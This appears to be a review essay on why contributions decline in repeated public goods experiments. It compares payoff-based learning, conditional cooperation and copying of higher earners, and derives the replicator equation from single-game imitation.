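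In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) looked at 288 people who played a public goods game without any information between rounds. Those who had contributed less than their groupmates tended to contribute more the next time, and those who had contributed more tended to contribute less. Players couldn't see what the others had done, so this was not conformity, although it looks like it. People near the bottom of the range have more room to go up than down, and an unusually low contribution is partly an accident that the next choice is unlikely to repeat (regression to the mean).

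### Three explanations of falling contributions

In a typical repeated public goods experiment, people start by contributing 40% to 50% of their money and contribute less as the game goes on. Copying those who earn more would explain this decline, since defectors earn more, but two other explanations also predict it.

Contributions may fall because of individual learning, in which people misjudge the game at first and discover from their own earnings that contributing costs them money. They may also fall because of conditional cooperation, in which people are willing to contribute about as much as others do but resent being worse off than someone who gives nothing. Conditional cooperators start out optimistic, meet people who contribute less than they expected, and cut back.

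Much of the support for conditional cooperation comes from experiments in which people state in advance how much they would give for each possible contribution by the others. About half say they would give more if others did. These answers are hard to interpret if people don't understand the game. The usual repeated experiment doesn't resolve this, because people see both the others' contributions and their own earnings. Generous groupmates raise a person's earnings, so someone who gives more after a good round may be returning a favour or repeating a choice that seemed profitable.

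Experimenters therefore have to change what people see to tell the explanations apart. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* (2021) recommends doing this, and recording what people ask to see, to distinguish imitation from self-evaluation. In the linear public goods game, the three explanations predict different effects from such changes.

| Change to the experiment | Copying higher earners | Individual learning | Conditional cooperation |
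|---|---|---|---|
| People see only their own earnings | No decline | Decline | Decline only if people work out what others gave |
| People see contributions but no earnings | Little decline | Little decline | Decline |
| People also see what others earned | Faster decline | No effect | No effect |
| Computers replace the other players | No decline | Decline | No decline |
| The group is larger | Little effect if others' earnings are visible | Slower decline | Little effect |

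The predictions assume that people do not calculate everyone's earnings from the contributions. Someone who fully understands the game can do this, so seeing the earnings tells them nothing new.

### Learning from one's own earnings

*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, 2015) compared how well several rules explained individual choices in games that gave people different amounts of information. A learning rule under which people try to raise their own income explained the choices best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of contributing became clearer.

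*Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) studied such learning in 236 participants, who each made 80 decisions in groups of four that changed every round. In the black-box version, people put up to 40 coins into what the instructions described as a mathematical function with a random component. They did not know that other people were involved, and saw only their own earnings. In the other versions, they knew the rules and saw the others' contributions, and in one of these they also saw the others' earnings.

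When their earnings fell, people in the black box were more likely to change their contribution, and they changed it by more. If a change raised their earnings, they tended to go further in the same direction, and if it didn't, they tended to reverse it. This resembles reinforcement learning, which can produce the replicator equation without copying. People with full information showed the same habits. An earlier analysis of these data found that very different information can lead to similar overall patterns of play, so a fall in the average contribution is weak evidence of which rule people follow.

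Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in the ordinary game. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. Each person had 20 units per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6, so each unit contributed returned 0.4 to the contributor. Nobody saw what the others earned.

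| What people saw after each round | Groups | Change in contributions per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | −1.0 |
| The others' contributions | 53 | −1.9 |
| Their own earnings | 40 | −3.6 |
| Both | 40 | −3.4 |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% even among people who saw only their own earnings and so had nobody to copy. Showing people earnings as well as contributions nearly doubled the rate of decline, although anyone who understood the game could have worked out the earnings from the contributions. Both results fit individual learning. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing others' contributions small or negligible, but their data do not rule out a considerable one. Compared with seeing nothing, the estimates range from a decline 0.5 points per round slower to one 2.2 points faster. The upper end exceeds the 1.7-point effect of showing earnings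 instead of contributions.

The participants also played one round with computers programmed to choose at random. Contributing in that round benefited nobody, yet 82% of the participants did so before the main game. They gave 41% of their money on average, close to the roughly 47% they gave in the first round with real people. After the main game they gave the computers less, and contributions fell the most among those who had seen their earnings.

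Confusion may not explain all of this. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a person who wants to maximise income should take the others' contributions into account, only 25% correctly said no. But 49% of those who answered correctly still gave money to the computers after the main game. They may have believed that contributing always pays, which would also have led them to answer no, or they may not have cared much about losing the 0.30 francs that a full contribution cost.

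### When learning is difficult

If people learn from their own earnings, they should learn more slowly when those earnings depend mostly on others. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, measured a player's influence as the part of the possible range of earnings that the player controls. Let m = r/N be the return on a unit paid in. A full contribution changes the contributor's own earnings by |1 − m|, and the N − 1 others can add up to m(N − 1). The player's influence is therefore

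|1 − m|/[|1 − m| + m(N − 1)].

In the five-player game with r = 3, this is 0.4/2.8, or about 14%. With r = 4.5 it falls below 3%, so a cooperator who tries defecting would hardly notice the gain among the payoff changes caused by other players.

Burton-Chellew and West tested the idea with a black-box game of 16 rounds. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, players' influence over their own income was 43%, and contributions fell from 46% to 15%. When larger groups or a higher return lowered influence to 11% or 12%, contributions finished just above 50%. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022), people still learned to improve their income in groups of 12 or with a return of 0.8, even when their groupmates were computers that played at random.

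Burton-Chellew and West then collected 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell by 2.4 percentage points per round. The decline was faster where players had more influence over their own earnings, which the theory of conditional cooperation does not explain. The experiments differed in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, but it agrees with the black-box results.

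Another check used ten games, with 255 participants, in which contributing everything was best for both the contributor and the group. People began by contributing only 66% of what they could, although anyone who understood the game, selfish or generous, would have contributed everything. Contributions then changed in the profitable direction more quickly where players had more influence, as in the ordinary games.

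Conditional cooperators could still exist alongside learners. But Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, found that people become less willing to match others' contributions with experience, so disappointed expectations cannot fully explain the decline in contributions. Learning about payoffs also matters outside public goods games. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that people in a competitive environment cooperated less in the long run when they could see their own payoffs.

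### Seeing what others earn

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to copy higher earners, but a public goods experiment by Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West let them do so. It included eight social learning treatments with 24 people each, and treatments with 48 people each in which information came from within the group. Information about others never increased cooperation and usually lowered it. Cooperation was lowest when people could observe how successful people behaved. Given the choice, people preferred copying the successful, who contributed less, to copying common behavior.

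By the last round, the median contribution was below 3 of 20 units in every treatment with information, and in five of the eight social learning treatments at least half of the participants contributed nothing.

In the 237 published games, contributions also fell faster when people could see their groupmates' earnings, and a player's influence over their own earnings then mattered less. Burton-Chellew and West explain that whoever contributes less within a group always earns more, so players can learn that contributing less earns more by comparing groupmates, even when their own earnings are too noisy to learn from.

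This is good evidence that people use others' success, but it doesn't establish that they copy in the way the replicator equation requires. Someone who notices once that low contributors earn more may stop contributing for good, without meeting another defector. But under the equation, a cooperator's chance of switching depends on how often they meet a defector, so it should be low when defectors are rare. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying the number of defectors a person sees while keeping the difference in earnings the same.

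*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* also reports that copying higher earners fit contributions in an online social dilemma better than copying prestigious people or the majority. However, according to a simulation in the same article, participants' general inclination to cooperate was a more likely cause of the cooperation than any of these kinds of copying.

### People who watch success and people who watch the majority

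In these comparisons, all participants in a treatment receive the same information, but van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, let participants choose what to see. In the first part of the experiment, 200 participants in Groningen played several kinds of games in groups of five for 20 rounds each. Before every decision, they could pay to see up to four pieces of information about the previous round. Most requests were for either the choices of all four groupmates or the choices and earnings of two.

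People differed consistently in which information they wanted. Of the 145 who requested it in all three kinds of social game, 69 always favoured choices alone, 23 always favoured choices with earnings, and 53 varied. When 160 of the participants returned a month later, their preferences were much the same.

For this second part, van den Berg and colleagues formed 16 groups of people who watched the majority, eight groups of people who watched success, and eight mixed groups. In a social dilemma where defecting paid more on average, the groups that watched the majority cooperated significantly more (p = 0.013) and earned more than the groups that watched success. The two types cooperated almost equally often in the first round (36% and 35%), before anyone had seen how others played. The later difference therefore seems to come from how they learned, although people chose their own type, and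 the types may differ in other ways.

Participants who looked at earnings behaved much as payoff-copying models assume. Whether they had cooperated or defected, they were more likely to switch when the other strategy had earned more, and they mostly kept their strategy when the difference was small.

Among participants who looked only at choices, cooperators were more likely to continue when more of their groupmates cooperated, while defectors switched to cooperation 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw. These groups settled at intermediate levels of cooperation, unlike the conformists in Boyd and Richerson's models, whose rule would make groups more uniform.

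The participants requested information before only about 36% of their decisions, so in most rounds they could not have copied anyone's latest choice. When they didn't look, cooperators cooperated again 63% of the time and defectors switched to cooperation 16% of the time. Those two probabilities alone would keep cooperation at about 30%, where as many people would stop cooperating as start. Under payoff copying without exploration, cooperation would fall towards zero.

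### Choosing a person to learn from

Newer work examines how people choose whom to observe, which the copying models treat as random. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) points out that experimenters usually assign people a fixed partner, but in daily life people choose their sources, for example when deciding whose restaurant tips to trust.

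*Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* (2025) reports that people preferred to learn from consistent, high-performing partners, although in theory a partner who often experiments could show them options they hadn't tried. People with this preference relied more on imitating what their partner did. The task was not a public goods game, so the result supports the general idea of copying the successful but doesn't measure its effect on cooperation. It also casts doubt on the assumption that people observe others at random. If high earners attract more observers, payoffs affect both whom people notice and whom they copy.

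*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) replaces copying with introspection for cases in which people play with different partners. The article treats imitation between pairs as less plausible in these cases because a strategy that works against one person's partners may not work against another's. In its model, players reconsider their own strategies one at a time.

### Averages and individuals

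Theorists reply to such findings that the replicator equation describes averages, and can do so accurately even if no individual follows the rule behind it. *Evolutionary advantages of turning points in human cooperative behaviour* (2021) acknowledges that its copying rule may not represent how people really change their behaviour, but expects some of the main results to appear under more realistic rules too.

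The mathematics partly supports this. Helbing's general rule allows people to copy lower earners or ignore their own payoffs, and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. If everyone occasionally failed to look at others, the population would still follow the equation, but more slowly. In the experiment with 400 students, the net movement towards defection rose with the difference in earnings, even though many individual choices looked random.

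Averaging fails, however, when differences between people persist. Suppose that half of a population never changes strategy, the other half copies higher earners, and half of each group cooperates at first. Cooperation initially changes at the same speed as in a uniform population where everyone copies at half the rate. It then falls towards zero in the uniform population, but never below 25% in the divided one, because the cooperators who never change remain. The preferences that van den Berg and colleagues measured lasted at least a month, so real populations may resemble the divided one.

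Averages can also hide copying. A study in 14 Indian villages found neither conformity nor copying of the successful in a social dilemma. Van den Berg and colleagues reply that the analysis assumed that all villagers used the same rule, so it could have missed a mixture in which some conformed and others copied the successful.

### When exploring is common

Many predictions about finite populations assume that new strategies arrive one at a time. At the students' rate of 25%, about four members of a group of 16 would switch spontaneously each round. That rate is far above the threshold given by Traulsen's 2006 formula, which leaves out payoffs. Under the formula, a population of 16 with two strategies is mostly mixed once the mutation rate exceeds 1/18, or about 6%.

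The effect is just as large in an infinite population. Let a fraction ε of all revisions in the five-player public goods game be coin tosses between cooperation and defection. The remaining revisions follow a copying rule that moves people to defection at the rate ax(1 − x), where a is 1/7 under proportional imitation at its fastest and 1 under "imitate the better". Then

dx/dt = ε(1/2 − x) − (1 − ε)ax(1 − x).

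A coin toss changes a person's strategy half the time, so the rate of spontaneous switching is ε/2. Cooperation settles at the level where dx/dt is zero.

| Spontaneous switching | Cooperation under proportional imitation | Cooperation under "imitate the better" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 1% |
| 10% | 37% | 11% |
| 25% | 46% | 29% |

Both rules predict that nearly everyone defects when exploration is rare. At the measured exploration rate, they predict that cooperation is common, even though contributing is no more profitable and nobody prefers it. An experimenter who finds 30% or 40% cooperation at the end of a game therefore can't conclude from that level alone that the participants are generous.

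Predictions about punishment also depend on the exploration rate. In the 2009 model, cooperators outnumber punishers and defectors only when about half of all updates are random. The students' behaviour in the 2010 experiment corresponds to about the same share of random choices, averaged over the game. But the students could not punish anyone, so the experiment does not test that prediction.

Results for rare exploration may still apply to people who know a situation well, because the students chose less randomly as they gained experience. Spontaneous switching fell from about 38% to 15% over the 25 rounds. If it kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would reach 1% by about round 95.

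## Copying after a single game, 2024 to 2026

In many of these experiments, participants who looked at others' earnings saw the result of one round, which depended partly on who else was in the group. Many simulations of imitation also have a person compare earnings from a single game with someone else's and copy only if the other person earned more. Traulsen and colleagues' 2005 derivation of the replicator equation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that people compare expected payoffs and can copy someone who earns less.

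José Fontanari tried to close this gap in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, which calls both assumptions too restrictive and unnecessary. To know an expected payoff, a person would have to play many games against the whole population before each decision. Using expected payoffs can also change the process. In one voting game, all players have the same expected payoff, but their payoffs in any single game differ. They would keep switching strategies if they compared payoffs from single games, but would never switch if they compared expected payoffs.

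The result was older. People also see single payoffs in Schlag's theorem, and Loginov credits Schlag with showing that proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation in both cases. *Stochastic evolution in populations of ideas* (Nicole, Sollich and Galla, 2016) showed that the 2005 rule doesn't need averages either. In that version, two people each play once against the same third person and then compare payoffs. A textbook chapter, *Agent-based models vs ODE models*, lists three copying rules that give the replicator equation after one game with a random partner. Fontanari added an elementary proof for upward-only copying that also covers games in groups.

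### The proof

Each of M people uses strategy A or strategy B and plays one game with randomly chosen others. Let u be the payoff to a user of A in that game, and v the payoff to a user of B. At each step, two people are chosen at random, and the first may copy the second's strategy. Under proportional imitation, the first person copies the second only if the second earned more, with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by Δ, the largest possible difference.

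Now follow one particular person. After the step, this person uses A in any of these cases:

- The person used A and was not picked to reconsider.
- The person used A and was picked, but the model also used A.
- The person used A and was picked, the model used B, and the person kept A.
- The person used B and was picked, the model used A and had earned more, and the person switched.

In a two-player game each strategy has two possible payoffs, so the last two cases split into four each, which makes ten events in all. The proof adds up their probabilities.

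Let P(u) be the probability that the person uses A and has earned u, and Q(v) the probability that the person uses B and has earned v. Let I(u) and J(v) be the numbers of people in the population with those strategies and payoffs. Write [z]⁺ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Most of the terms cancel, and the probability of using A changes in one step by

(1/M) Σ {Q(v) × I(u)/(M − 1) × [u − v]⁺ − P(u) × J(v)/(M − 1) × [v − u]⁺}/Δ,

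where the sum runs over all pairs of payoffs u and v. The first term describes switches from B to A, and the second describes switches from A to B.

Nothing distinguishes one person from another in advance. In a very large population, the share of people who use A and have earned u is therefore P(u), and the share who use B and have earned v is Q(v). With a time step of 1/M, the expression becomes

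dx/dt = (1/Δ) Σ P(u)Q(v){[u − v]⁺ − [v − u]⁺},

where x is the frequency of A. For any pair of payoffs, only one of the two bracketed terms is above zero. If u is larger, the difference in braces is u − v, and if v is larger, it is −(v − u), which is the same thing. The one-sided rule thus adds up to a two-sided difference:

dx/dt = (1/Δ) Σ P(u)Q(v)(u − v) = (1/Δ) x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

The last step holds because the sum of P(u)u is x times the expected payoff of A, and likewise for B. The result is the replicator equation at a constant speed.

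Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, apply the same rule to citizens who may commit a crime and inspectors who may check on them. A crime brings a gain g, and a criminal who meets an inspection also pays a penalty p, which is larger than g. If a share y of inspectors carry out inspections, a law-abiding citizen who looks at a criminal sees an unpunished one with probability 1 − y and would gain g by copying. A criminal who looks at a law-abiding citizen has just been punished with probability y and would gain p − g. The net pull towards crime is

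(1 − y)g − y(p − g) = g − yp,

which is exactly the expected payoff of a crime.

### Groups of N and the missing rigour

The derivation uses only the list of possible payoffs and their probabilities. In a public goods game, a cooperator and a defector can each earn one of N amounts, depending on how many of their co-players cooperate. The sums then have more terms, but every step stays the same.

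However, the two people must have played in separate groups. *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma* points out that their shares of the public good do not cancel in that case. If they played in the same group, the shares would cancel, and a defector would always be ahead by the full contribution c. In the five-player game with r = 3 and c = 1, this would make the gap 1 instead of 0.4, and cooperation would fall two and a half times as fast. With r = 6, contributing raises a player's own payoff, so cooperation spreads when people compare themselves with members of other groups but declines when they compare themselves only with members of their own.

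Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, worked out this effect for two-player games. If the copier and the model play with separate random partners, then under a linear rule the number of games per person changes only how much payoffs vary, which has no effect in an infinite population. If the two also play each other, the equation changes. In one snowdrift game, 70% of the population would cooperate at equilibrium, but only 50% would if each person played four games, one of them always against the person they compare themselves with. Participants in public goods experiments usually see the earnings of their own groupmates, so Fontanari's proof does not apply directly to those experiments.

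Fontanari describes the proof as "admittedly non-rigorous". It replaces the random population shares with probabilities at a single moment, then treats the result as a smooth path. A rigorous proof would show how large the population must be for the random process to stay close to that path for a given length of time. Schlag proved such a result for his own model. According to *Mean Dynamics*, these smooth approximations are good over finite time spans in large populations where few people reconsider at once.

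The derivation also depends on people playing new games before each comparison. If they kept comparing old payoffs, those who had been unlucky with a strategy would tend to have left it already, so the payoffs of its remaining users would overstate how well it does on average.

### Five players, half of them cooperating

In the game with N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, each cooperating co-player adds 0.6 to a person's payoff, while the person's own cooperation reduces it by 0.4. A cooperator therefore earns more than a defector from another group whenever the cooperator has more cooperating co-players. When half of a large population cooperates, the two have the same number with probability 70/256, or about 27%. The cooperator has more in half of the remaining cases, and so earns more in about 36% of comparisons.

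Under proportional imitation, the population still changes at the speed set by the mean payoff gap of −0.4. A cooperator who looks at a defector would gain 0.58 on average, counting cases without a gain as zero, and switches with probability 0.58/2.8, or 21%. A defector who looks at a cooperator would gain 0.18 on average and switches with probability 6.5%. The difference between these probabilities is one in seven, which is also the probability that a cooperator switches when people compare expected payoffs and no defector switches.

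Other rules do not have this property. The table gives the chances of switching at 50% cooperation, rounded to whole percentages.

| Rule and payoffs compared | Cooperator copies defector | Defector copies cooperator | Net movement to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation, expected | 14% | 0% | 14% |
| Proportional imitation, single game | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Copy anyone who earned more, expected | 100% | 0% | 100% |
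| Copy anyone who earned more, single game | 64% | 36% | 27% |
| Fermi rule with w = 10, expected | 98% | 2% | 96% |
| Fermi rule with w = 10, single game | 66% | 34% | 32% |

Under proportional imitation, cooperation takes 31 units of time to fall from 90% to 10%, whether people compare expected payoffs or payoffs from a single game. If people copy anyone who earned more, the decline takes 4.4 units with expected payoffs but about 13 with single-game payoffs. Luck has a similar effect under the Fermi rule, making people respond less to the true difference in payoffs. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007) describe this effect as a higher temperature, a term from physics, in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*.

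In a finite population, proportional imitation based on payoffs from a single game causes more switching in both directions than imitation based on expected payoffs, for the same net change. At 50% cooperation, random fluctuations are about 1.4 times as large. The population still cannot reach universal cooperation by chance. The last defector always plays with four cooperators and earns 2.4, more than any cooperator can, and so never copies anyone.

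### Do nonlinear rules ever give the replicator equation?

Fontanari also states that the replicator equation does not follow if the chance of copying is a nonlinear function of the payoff difference, as it is under the Fermi rule. This claim does not hold for every game. Proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation even though it is nonlinear in one sense, since nobody copies a lower earner. Schlag's theorem requires only that the net movement between two people be linear in the payoff difference.

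Even a nonlinear net movement can give the exact replicator equation in particular games. Loginov studied people who copy anyone who earned more than they did in a single game. If the game has only two possible payoffs, every gain is the same size, so this rule, which ignores the size of gains, differs from proportional imitation only in speed. Loginov also gives a coordination game with four different payoffs in which the two rules produce the same equation because their differences cancel.

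*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) relies on the Fermi rule's weak-selection approximation to describe a large population of imitators with a replicator equation. However, Schlag's theorem implies that Fontanari's claim is right for games in general.

### Losing the equation without changing the outcome

A population can stop following the replicator equation and still end up in the same place. In the compulsory linear game, the payoff difference between a defector and a cooperator from separate groups is

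c(1 − r/N) + (rc/N)(J − K),

where J and K are now the numbers of cooperators among the defector's and the cooperator's co-players. In a large well-mixed population, J and K have the same distribution, so the defector is as likely to have m more cooperating co-players as m fewer.

Suppose everyone uses the same rule, under which the chance of copying rises with the payoff difference. Let ψ(z) be the net movement towards a strategy that earned z more. It rises with z, and ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), because a gain for one person is an equal loss for the other. Write d for the defector's fixed advantage c(1 − r/N), and e for the luck (rc/N)m. The cases of good and bad luck then contribute

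ψ(d + e) + ψ(d − e) = ψ(e + d) − ψ(e − d),

which is positive because e + d is larger than e − d. Every such pair of cases moves people towards defection, so cooperation declines from any mixture. The rule affects only the speed.

The argument fails if cooperators and defectors respond differently to the same payoff difference, as the 400 students in the 2010 grid experiment did. Cooperation could then persist if cooperators were reluctant enough to switch, although those students leaned towards defection.

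Loginov proved a related result for two-player games with any number of strategies. Copying anyone who earned more in a single game eliminates every strategy that earns less than some other single strategy no matter what the opponent does. This holds even though a strategy with a higher average payoff can lose users under the rule.

### Loners and their certain income

Luck can change the outcome when it affects some strategies more than others, as in Schlag's example of a safe action that displaces a better but riskier one. In one of Loginov's games, a risky strategy earns 10 when it meets itself and 0 otherwise, while a safe one always earns 3. If people copy anyone who earned more, the risky strategy takes over only if its initial share is above 50%, compared with above 30% under the replicator equation.

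Being a loner in the optional public goods game is a safe strategy of this kind. With N = 5, r = 3 and a loner's income of 1, the share of loners at the rest point is 46% under the replicator equation and about 54% if people copy anyone who earned more in a single game. In the second case, cooperators and defectors make up about 23% each.

The shift arises because part of the cooperators' advantage in small groups has no effect under this rule. In a group of two, a cooperator earns 2 if the partner cooperates and 0.5 if the partner defects, while a defector earns 1.5 or 0. Both do better than a loner in the first case and worse in the second. A loner who considers only who earned more is therefore equally likely to copy either of them, although the cooperator always earns 0.5 more than a defector would with the same partner. At the new rest point, cooperators do not spread even though they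 earn about 0.08 more than defectors on average.

The difference is larger when few people take part. With 90% loners and equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the ratio of cooperators to defectors grows about eleven times more slowly than under proportional imitation at its fastest. Cooperation can still recover after most people have left the game, but it takes much longer.

The loner's income also affects whether people leave the game. Suppose it is 1.5, almost everyone takes part, and 78% of participants cooperate. Participants earn 1.56 on average, so loners become rarer under the replicator equation. But only 46% of participants earn more than 1.5, so loners become more common if people copy anyone who earned more than they did. With a loner's income of 0.5, people who copy this way stay in the game at levels of cooperation at which they would leave under the replicator equation.

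### Remembering only the last payoff

In repeated games, people can use strategies that respond to a partner's earlier moves. A single round may not show how well such a strategy works. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2024) asked whether people could still learn to reciprocate if they compared only the payoffs from their last round with their last partner.

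In their main model, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. A strategy specifies the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and the chance after the partner defects. The second chance measures generosity. People copy by the Fermi rule, and new strategies are rare. With a cost of 1 and a population of 100, the average cooperation rates were as follows.

| Payoffs compared | b = 3 | b = 10 |
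|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs | 52% | 98% |
| Last round only | 37% | 51% |

This is because people with short memories must forgive less often for cooperation to last. Suppose everyone in a population returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q, except for one person who always defects. In a long game, the defector earns an average of qb per round, while the others earn b − c. If people compare expected payoffs, cooperation is therefore safe as long as q is below 1 − c/b, which is 0.9 when b is 10 and c is 1.

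If people compare only the last round, the defector has just earned either b, more than anyone else, or nothing. When people nearly always copy higher earners, the result depends on which of these happens more often, so q must be below 1/2 however large b is. A higher benefit then does little to protect cooperation. It also took more new strategies to replace defectors, 798 on average, compared with 159 when people compared expected payoffs.

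Most of the difference disappears when people remember slightly more. If they average their last two payoffs and b is more than twice c, a defector looks better only after being forgiven twice. This happens with probability q², so q can be as high as 0.71. In simulations with two or more remembered payoffs, cooperation was close to its level with expected payoffs. The difference also disappears under weak selection, because the Fermi rule is then nearly linear.

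### Noisy payoffs in 2025 and 2026

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) also used payoffs from very few partners. Each person picks one other player for an infinitely repeated game and may be picked by others, so the number of games each person plays varies by chance. People then add up their payoffs and copy by the Fermi rule. In populations of 1,000 with 1% mutation, strategies based on the last two rounds reached the highest possible payoff in almost every game Nowak tried, including Prisoner's Dilemmas in which a cooperator gives up almost as much as the partner gains.

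Nowak's players compare average payoffs over whole repeated games, and adding more partners did not change the results. Glynatsi and colleagues had found such averages to be nearly as good as expected payoffs. Nowak attributes the success to population size and frequent mutation. Together these keep a variety of strategies in the population, which slows its drift towards unconditional cooperation that defectors could exploit.

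In Ishikawa and Fontanari's inspection game, by contrast, chance changes the conclusion. The replicator equations predict endless cycles around a crime rate that does not depend on the penalty. In finite populations the cycles end when one behaviour takes over, and a heavy penalty makes crime more likely to disappear. A penalty only slightly larger than the gain from crime also works well, while intermediate penalties work worst.

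All these models give each person separate luck, which averages out in a large population, unlike luck that affects everyone at once. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) adds a random term to the game's payoffs, redrawn each generation, so that all encounters of the same kind in that generation have the same luck. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2016), in *Imitation dynamics with payoff shocks*, proved that strict Nash equilibria remain stable under imitation however large the shocks are. Universal defection in the compulsory public goods game is such an equilibrium.

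Fontanari's result is also limited to well-mixed populations. *Games on graphs* (2013) compared single-game and average payoffs in network simulations, with 40 set-ups for each. Cooperation levels differed markedly and were generally higher with single-game payoffs.
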